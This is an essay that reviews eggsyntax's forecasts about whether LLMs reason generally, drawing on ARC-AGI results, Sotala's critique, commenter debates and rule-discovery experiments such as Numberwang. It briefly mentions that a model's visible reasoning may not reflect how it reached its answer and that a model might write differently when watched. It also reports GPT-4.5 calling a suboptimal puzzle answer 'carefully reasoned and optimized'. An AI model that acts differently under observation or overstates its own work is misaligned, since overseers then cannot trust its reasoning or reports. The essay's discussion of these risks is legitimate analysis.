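Chollet's reaction matters more for eggsyntax's argument than the exact score. He had told Patel that he would change his mind if models adapted to truly novel tasks. In ARC Prize's report, he described o3 as "capable of adapting to tasks it has never encountered before". His description is stronger support for the claim that LLMs can reason generally than anything eggsyntax had cited in November. But he drew a different lesson about scaling, arguing that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to these results and that "further progress is about new ideas". He also didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score below 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2.

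The two forecasts about later generations are easier to judge. eggsyntax thought "o2" might fall short even with scaffolding and o3 would probably succeed. OpenAI skipped the name o2, so o3 was o1's immediate successor, and it passed 85% with about a tenth of the 10,000 calls eggsyntax had allowed. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on the original ARC-AGI in July 2026, and GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5 both reached 98.5%. eggsyntax had assumed that each generation would increase training compute by as much as GPT-4 had over GPT-3. OpenAI hasn't published the figures to check this, but if the increases were smaller, the models reached 85% with less training compute than eggsyntax expected.

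By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The 100% score required software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. Under ARC Prize's standard set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The private set took longest to solve. After the competition moved to ARC-AGI-2, the top score in 2025 was only 24%. The top team's system kept training on the test puzzles as it worked and, according to Chollet and colleagues, relied heavily on synthetic data. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Several copies of a freely available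 Qwen model each wrote and tested programs for a puzzle, and a further step checked and revised their answers. The system ran on four modest graphics processors without internet access. It is close to the LLM plus "Python + a for loop" that eggsyntax had in mind in June, although Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many engineering choices.

Faisal reports that a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading LLM, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. A system can evidently get quite good at these puzzles without being able to do much else, which is a reason not to read too much into any ARC score.

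### AI doing AI research

The fifth forecast matters most for timelines, because AI that can do AI research might speed up its own development. In November 2024, eggsyntax thought o1 might already manage some original research with the right scaffolding. The company Sakana claimed it had already done this with older models, but eggsyntax found the claim overblown.

The clearest evidence since then of original research by LLMs comes from mathematics. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in the field, and OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize organisers think this work draws on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, including planning, memory and exploration.

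Progress in mathematics may not carry over to AI research, because the organisers were describing open problems that somebody has already formalised, and a researcher's hardest job is often deciding which question to ask. But much of AI research consists of writing programs and running experiments, and researchers can measure the results, much as they can check a proof. It would be surprising if systems that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis had nothing original to contribute to AI research.

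The forecast has therefore probably come true. AI companies reveal little about the design of their models, so it's hard to verify that they still use "the current architecture", but the leading systems are still LLMs with reasoning training and tools. Someone who takes "original AI research" to mean choosing a research direction and pursuing it without supervision could still say it hasn't happened. eggsyntax's wording is open to either reading, which is presumably why they didn't want to bet on it.

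### eggsyntax's later positions

eggsyntax later collected the posts into a sequence, *General Reasoning in LLMs*. The introduction is undated but refers to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, eggsyntax considers the question "answered to my satisfaction" and sees no fundamental limit in the architecture that would keep LLMs from scaling to AGI and beyond. They are 85% confident that LLMs will contribute meaningfully to AI research and 80% confident that they will reach AGI, which they define as being able to do most cognitive tasks as well as most people. Both figures assume that progress continues as expected, without a shortage of data or computing power.

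The 85% isn't really comparable to the 80% of November 2024, because "contributing meaningfully" is easier than "original research" and the newer figure comes with a condition. If any AI that qualifies as AGI could also contribute to AI research, the 85% and the newer 80% estimate for AGI imply about a 94% chance (0.80 ÷ 0.85) that LLMs able to contribute to research will go on to reach AGI. eggsyntax apparently expects few obstacles after that point. As before, they give no dates.

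In a December 2025 review of the June post, eggsyntax sounded less settled. They wrote that its advice to be unsure whether LLMs can reason generally was "still somewhat true", though the evidence that they can had become significantly stronger. This can mostly be reconciled with the introduction, because the two address different questions. In the introduction, eggsyntax asked whether anything in the architecture will stop LLMs in future, and "answered" meant that more work on the question no longer seemed the best use of their time. An 80% estimate also leaves a one-in-five chance of being wrong. In the review, they asked how general LLMs' reasoning is now, and noted that nobody has a good account of which problems count as new to a model trained on so much text. Still, a reader who saw only the introduction would think eggsyntax was more certain than the review suggests.

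The review also gives the November post slightly too much credit. eggsyntax wrote that essentially all the sceptical evidence they had found most compelling "no longer held for frontier models four months later". This is fair for Blocksworld, but o1-preview had only matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ARC-AGI. The ARC-AGI evidence stopped holding after six months, when o3 arrived.

Oddly, eggsyntax did not mention o3 in the review. They wrote that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had "quietly crossed the winning threshold" of 85% on the original ARC-AGI, whereas Chollet and Knoop had predicted that LLM-based systems would stall far below it. But the o3 preview had scored 87.5% a year earlier, and ARC Prize had presented that result at a launch event with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One could discount the score because of its cost, or because OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was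 a different version. In that case, Gemini 3 Deep Think may have been the first publicly available model to pass 85%. Either way, Chollet and Knoop's prediction failed, and sooner than eggsyntax implied.

### Sotala's case for further breakthroughs

Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, argued in April 2025 that LLMs still lacked something essential. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (Sotala, 2025) collects failures that seem out of keeping with the models' other abilities. One involved a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solution, pieces disappeared and came back. GPT-4.5 took 30 moves and described its answer as "carefully reasoned and optimized", though the shortest solution takes 15.

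Yet when Sotala first asked Claude how one might solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm. When it was then given the actual puzzle, it wrote a program and found the 15-move solution. It had the relevant knowledge but hadn't applied it unprompted. Claude made similar slips in fiction. In one story, a character left an object in her jacket, put the jacket in a closet, and later touched the object in her pocket.

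Sotala suspected that LLMs find the stored pattern closest to a problem and fill in the details, without checking whether the pattern fits. He expected them to keep improving on benchmarks and on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, but to produce few novel results and generalise poorly elsewhere. If he was right, AGI within about five years would require a breakthrough.

He anticipated that AI companies might fix the failures he listed, and wrote that this would not change his mind at all, because a model can learn any specific task through training. That is reasonable, but it makes his view hard to test. He did say his view would shift if generalisation again improved with model size at the rate it used to.

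eggsyntax replied that this was plausible but that people should be "pretty uncertain". They thought that losing track of a game board was a reliability problem, which ordinary computer memory and tools could fix, and that people are also bad at searching through large numbers of possible moves. They weren't convinced that scaling had stopped working. They also pointed to the long record of failed predictions about what LLMs would never do. Sotala answered that his prediction was different. He expected LLMs to master any task that people pointed out and then to fail in puzzling ways at others. The record could also be read the other way, he added, since each new model had disappointed people who hoped it would finally stop relying on templates.

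Sotala conceded more about reasoning models than eggsyntax had asked him to. He had been about 70% confident that they wouldn't change the overall picture. While replying to another commenter, he wrote that he would consider the matter "from an opposite angle", then noticed that a model could learn to take the same general-purpose step. A model could also learn to check its draft for anything unrealistic or contradictory, which might catch most of the failures he had listed. He lowered his confidence to 30% at most. Because the companies went on to build mainly reasoning models, this concession considerably weakened his argument against short timelines.

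Readers tried newer models on similar tasks during 2025, with mixed results. o3 solved the sliding puzzle by writing a search program, and o4-mini found a 15-move solution on its first attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right algorithm but answered 23 without running it. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode blocked a tic-tac-toe trap that had repeatedly beaten o1, while ordinary GPT-5 failed to block it. But o4-mini allowed checkmate within six moves of a chess game, and Claude Opus 4 flagged messages of fewer than ten sentences as breaking a ten-sentence maximum. This is roughly the pattern Sotala predicted, though most of these were single attempts, and the models are now at least a generation old.

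Sotala's expectation of few novel results has fared worse, since few mathematical results are more important than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He expected LLMs to do well in mathematics, because proofs can be checked, but he expected high scores rather than major discoveries. The proof doesn't settle whether the same models generalise as well in work that is hard to check, which was the other half of his prediction.

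## What did commenters say, and could an experiment settle the dispute?

Most commenters on *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* accepted that o1-preview was a real advance, but they disagreed about what had caused it and how much further it could go.

### People reason badly too

One commenter, whose probabilities were close to eggsyntax's, argued that psychology experiments cast doubt on whether even people reason generally. They cited a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a simple rule, and most choose wrongly. The commenter thought participants in such experiments had little reason to care about the answer and gave the first one that came to mind. Psychologists call quick responses of this kind "System 1" and slow, deliberate thinking "System 2". The commenter argued that earlier LLMs had only something like System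 1, and that o1 did better because it worked through problems in steps. They concluded that whether pure scaling leads to general reasoning "doesn't matter", as long as LLMs can reason when training or scaffolding makes them work step by step.

The comparison with people explains some failures better than others. GPT-4 failed most disguised Blocksworld problems even when given a key to the vocabulary, so answering too quickly can't have been its only problem.

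eggsyntax agreed that people often aren't reasoning at all, but was less sure that scaffolding would be enough. They wanted to replace the vague term "general reasoning" with its components, and offered a provisional list of four:

- deduction (working out what must follow), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (finding a likely explanation)
- doing these carefully and step by step, with almost no avoidable errors
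- doing them in any domain
- using them to build a self-consistent internal model of the domain

The commenter objected that people don't meet this standard. The commenter said people make many errors, and get by because they can tell somewhat better than chance when they are right and then remember what worked. Their mental models of hard problems are also patchy. eggsyntax conceded that some of the criteria described "a scale rather than a threshold". By January 2025, eggsyntax asked only that a reasoner not make many errors "that a better reasoner could avoid", and doubted whether the definition needed the internal model.

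eggsyntax had said in June that generality comes in degrees, but the argument about timelines depends on a yes-or-no question, whether a further breakthrough is necessary. Answering it requires a threshold for how much reasoning is enough, and neither post sets one. Two people could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether LLMs are general reasoners, because one sets a higher threshold.

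In a later reply, apparently the same commenter gave a median guess of two years until human-level reasoning "on most problems, maybe all", but warned that models might still be unable to learn an arbitrary job. The two years ended in November 2026. The guess now looks, if anything, too cautious for mathematics, but models have done much worse in recent experiments on noticing something odd and investigating it.

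### Bigger models or better methods?

Other comments argued that the size of the base model might matter more than o1's new training. One commenter estimated that o1's base model, probably from the GPT-4 generation, had taken at most 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Companies had only just acquired enough chips to go well beyond that scale, so the commenter thought the failures of GPT-4-class models were weak evidence about larger ones. The commenter expected OpenAI to have a model with about four times as much training computation early in 2025. Another comment suggested that o1 was about as smart as its base model and just better at "packaging its intelligence" into long reasoning traces.

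eggsyntax hesitated to accept this limit. OpenAI might have given o1 so much extra training that it was no longer really the same model, and researchers kept finding ways to get more out of existing ones.

A later account by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports that hesitation. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. These models are far more capable than o1, but training them took less computation than the commenter's upper limit for o1's base model.

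Kaplan's account is evidence against the idea that o1's successors needed a much larger training run. It also differs from Aschenbrenner's forecast, in which computing power and better algorithms contributed about equally. But the account covers one company, and Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The account doesn't show that base models stopped mattering, since better algorithms can also produce a better base model from the same amount of computation.

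Commenters also discussed rumours that scaling had begun to disappoint. One reader credited Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel with predicting a slowdown. Gietelink Oldenziel declined most of the credit, replying that further scaling would be as big as its enthusiasts expected and that "an enormous advance" would come in addition to that.

### Hard mathematics

Noosphere89 pointed to FrontierMath, a new set of hundreds of original problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. At the time, AI systems solved under 2% of them. Another commenter had expected o1-preview to do better, since mathematics should benefit most from step-by-step reasoning. The commenter wondered whether extremely difficult problems were also the least like its training data.

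If so, the barrier didn't last long. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd reports that models reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. He had predicted 32% by the end of that year, and he was more optimistic than most forecasters. The score is strong evidence that o1-preview failed because it was an early model, not because of a limit of LLMs. It is weaker evidence about novelty, because some very hard problems can be solved by combining known techniques.

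The same commenter wanted to see o1 tested on chess and Go. eggsyntax was interested but thought the results would be weaker evidence about general reasoning, because training data contains so much about both games.

### Had the models used up their data?

The most persistent sceptic in the comments doubted that success on toy problems meant LLMs would scale to AGI. This commenter argued that LLMs work in an environment that people have prepared for them in language, whereas people routinely deal with complexity that nobody has written down. The commenter added that the scaffolding connecting an LLM to the world might contain much of an AGI's intelligence and be harder to build than the LLM.

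eggsyntax replied that a system can't fully predict text without understanding the processes that produced it, including human minds and the physical world. The same kind of training had already extended to images and video, and text-only models had developed internal maps of globes and game boards.

The sceptic then argued that progress had been rapid because transformers arrived after humanity had accumulated a huge stock of writing, and each larger model extracted more from it. By 2024, the sceptic said, companies had used nearly all of that stock. The sceptic also suspected that researchers were reading their own ideas into the models, for instance when they chose how to plot a globe from a model's internal values. eggsyntax pointed out that researchers recover latitudes and longitudes with linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of those values. A method this simple can't work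 out much geography by itself, so the model must already store the locations in an accessible form.

eggsyntax partly agreed about data. They had heard that AI companies could still find perhaps three to ten times more human-made training data, which would be enough for the GPT-5 generation. After that, companies would need synthetic data, simulated environments or methods that learn more from each example.

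The sceptic offered predictions that people could check "in the next year or so", and eggsyntax said which of them would change their mind.

| The sceptic's prediction | Would it move eggsyntax? | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spots in the data, such as touch, will hold up further gains | Yes, if this clearly happened | Large gains continued |
| Progress will need less suitable data and far more computing power, noticeably so in 2025 | No, because both views predicted growing compute | Kaplan's figures point the other way for training runs at Anthropic |
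| Transformers will become less prominent in the systems that solve the next hard problems | Yes, a bit | LLMs are still at the centre of leading systems |
| Companies will have stronger reasons to develop new architectures | No, since eggsyntax expected a better one eventually | None has visibly replaced LLMs |
| Original machine-learning research by AI will need such compound systems or new architectures | Yes | Probably wrong, on indirect evidence |

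The predictions that eggsyntax accepted as real tests have so far turned out in eggsyntax's favour. The sceptic who made them doubted them almost at once. They looked up recent robotics research and found that transformers worked well on data they would have called unsuitable, but they kept the predictions "if only for the sake of accountability".

The sceptic may have been right that human text was running out, but a shortage of new text needn't stop progress, because training like o1's relies on the model's own attempts at problems.

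Another commenter cited an experiment in which simple video models generalised in ways that didn't match real physics. Given incomplete examples, they treated an object's shape as more likely to change than its velocity. eggsyntax, who had seen only a summary, compared this to teaching someone half the rules of an invented game and then asking about the other half. A wrong guess wouldn't show bad reasoning, because the examples didn't determine the answer.

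One reader thought a model that reasons in visible text might be among the safest forms of AGI, since people could check its thinking. eggsyntax agreed that this could help, but warned that the text may not match the reasoning that produced the answer, and that a model might write differently if it knew people were watching.

### Numberwang

eggsyntax told commenters that it was "fascinatingly difficult" to find unambiguous evidence of general reasoning. In January 2025, they and a collaborator, ncase, published a small experiment meant to provide some. *Numberwang* tests whether an LLM can discover a rule by experiment, a minimal version of scientific research.

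They wrote 60 rules about lists of whole numbers and randomly chose 10, spread across levels of difficulty. Each of 11 LLMs saw three lists that obeyed a rule. In each round the model stated its hypotheses and proposed five new lists, and a grader told it which obeyed the rule. The model had up to 19 rounds before giving a final answer.

One rule was that the number of elements in the list must be prime. o1-preview started with lists of five, three and seven numbers, and then tested these:

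| Round | What o1-preview varied | Lengths of its lists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared factors | 3 | All five passed |
| 2 | Zero, negatives, decimals, repeats, an empty list | 0 and 3 | The empty list and the decimals failed |
| 3 | Single numbers and more negatives | 1 and 3 | Every single-number list failed |
| 4 | Numbers around 99 and 100 | 1 and 2 | Only the single-number list failed |

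o1-preview concluded that any list of at least two integers was acceptable. Testing a single list of four numbers would have refuted this, but o1-preview never did so and stopped with 15 rounds unused. Only the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, informally called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, found the rule.

On average, the models discovered 11% of the rules. Four models found none and five found one each, while o1-preview found three and Sonnet four. Apart from basic errors, the main failure was confirmation bias. The models tended to run tests that fit their current hypothesis, despite repeated instructions in the prompt to look for counterexamples. Some added special cases to a failing hypothesis instead of dropping it.

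Formatting caused some of the failures. In about a quarter of cases, mostly with smaller models, the output wasn't valid in the required format. On average, two rules per model ended in errors that the software couldn't recover from, but excluding those rules would raise the overall success rate only from 11% to about 14% (12 of 88).

The sample was too small to rank the leading models. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Sonnet found only three rules in each of two reruns. It also had an advantage because eggsyntax and ncase had developed the prompt mostly with it and used it as the grader.

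### How does this fit the November update?

The results are a problem for eggsyntax's argument, which relied on o1-preview. Two months after eggsyntax cited its planning scores, the model did no better at discovering rules than Sonnet, a conventional LLM whose earlier version had already matched it on the public ARC-AGI puzzles. But the results don't contradict eggsyntax's narrower claim about Blocksworld, where the prompt states the rules and the solver mostly has to deduce what follows. *Numberwang* requires induction because the solver isn't given the rule, and there was little evidence to begin with that o1-preview had improved at induction.

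The human comparison in *Numberwang* also needs correcting. It dates Wason's original experiment to 2019 and reports that about 20% of people solved it. The study is from 1960, as *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes. Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to find the rule, which was that the numbers increase. Six people (21%) got it right with their first answer, and 21 (72%) eventually found it. The lower figure is the better comparison, since *Numberwang* accepted only one final answer. However, Wason used a misleading example and only one rule, the one eggsyntax and ncase rated easiest. They had no proper human baseline for their own test, only four informal games against each other, all of which they won within 11 turns.

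Later studies give better evidence that reasoning training helps. Jhaveri and colleagues tested 11 models on similar number rules. Switching on reasoning mode in three sizes of Qwen3 raised success from 6% to 21%, from 23% to 34% and from 33% to 41%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73%. The game was more forgiving than *Numberwang*, because a model had 45 guesses at the rule and needed only one to be right. Switching on reasoning didn't reduce the Qwen models' confirmation bias, but prompts that psychologists had developed for people did, and raised average success from 42% to 56%.

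*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers in Wason's test with words, partly because LLMs have probably read about the test. A model might see three kinds of vertebrate and have to discover that the hidden category is "animal". GPT-5.2 found 75% of the categories, while the best model without reasoning training found 41%. However, two small reasoning models did worse than every model without reasoning training.

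Their analysis also clarifies what went wrong with the prime-number rule. Only examples outside a hypothesis can show that it is too narrow, but an example that fits the hypothesis can show that it is too broad. o1-preview's hypothesis was too broad, so the model needed to try more kinds of list that it expected to pass, and didn't need to look for lists that it expected to fail.

### The larger experiment

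*Numberwang* was a pilot for a more ambitious test. eggsyntax and ncase acknowledged that some or all of its rules had probably appeared in the models' training data, so the models might have succeeded from memory. For the main project, they planned to randomly generate miniature worlds with invented words. A world might contain eight "zorples", each with some amount of "zibblosity", and "splorficating" a zorple might double its zibblosity. The model would choose experiments, an automated lab assistant would report the outcomes, and the model would then predict new results or write down the world's laws.

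They asked readers to predict the outcome and to say in advance whether a surprising result would change their minds. One commenter with a physics degree expected most models to find something like Newton's laws if they could observe forces and accelerations directly. If the models could see only distances and times, the commenter thought that perhaps only o3 would succeed, but that all leading models would in six months.

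Others questioned whether the test should exist. They argued that benchmarks speed up AI progress by showing companies which methods work, and one thought a hard benchmark did this more than any clever scaffolding could. eggsyntax answered that nobody can choose adequate safety measures without knowing what models can do. But eggsyntax also avoided looking hard for ways to improve the models' scores, so the results may understate what the models could achieve.

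eggsyntax led the project with five teammates from January to April 2025 at AI Safety Camp, a programme for short research projects. The camp's summary reports that leading LLMs can discover the laws of such worlds, "although not yet reliably". In December 2025, eggsyntax added that the models succeeded "up to some level of complexity" and still owed readers a full report. None was on eggsyntax's list of posts in June 2026, and in August the introduction to *General Reasoning in LLMs* still described it as "forthcoming".

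This is a serious gap, because eggsyntax lists the experiment among the evidence in the sequence that settled the question for them. Without success rates, the names of the models or a measure of complexity, readers can't tell whether the models solved most of the worlds or only the simplest. eggsyntax gives the unreliability little weight, citing research from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which suggests that reliability improves fairly predictably over time. That may be true in general, but only repeated runs of the same test could show whether it holds for scientific discovery.

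Other groups have since built similar tests. *CausaLab* (2026) generates new causal laws for every trial, and *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) gives a model a limited number of experiments to find the law of a simulated world. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, began building its own test because it thought the debate over whether models can infer truly new rules was unresolved.

The most demanding published test is *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which put 12 LLMs in simulated rooms with altered physics without telling them that anything was unusual. In one room, a force drives a red ball north, and pushing any object switches the force off briefly. When the ball started moving unexpectedly, GPT-6 Astra put aside its planned test and worked out the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash encountered much the same thing but carried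 on with its original plan.

GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. When the researchers told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%. The percentages imply 42 runs in each condition, so the difference is only five runs and could be luck. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because the model usually stopped after about 40.

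These scores also depend on what counts as a discovery. Yang and colleagues required a model to state the law correctly and to support its whole report with experiments. GPT-6 Astra stated the law correctly in 19% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 16.7%, but none of Claude's reports had adequate experimental support, so its official score was zero.
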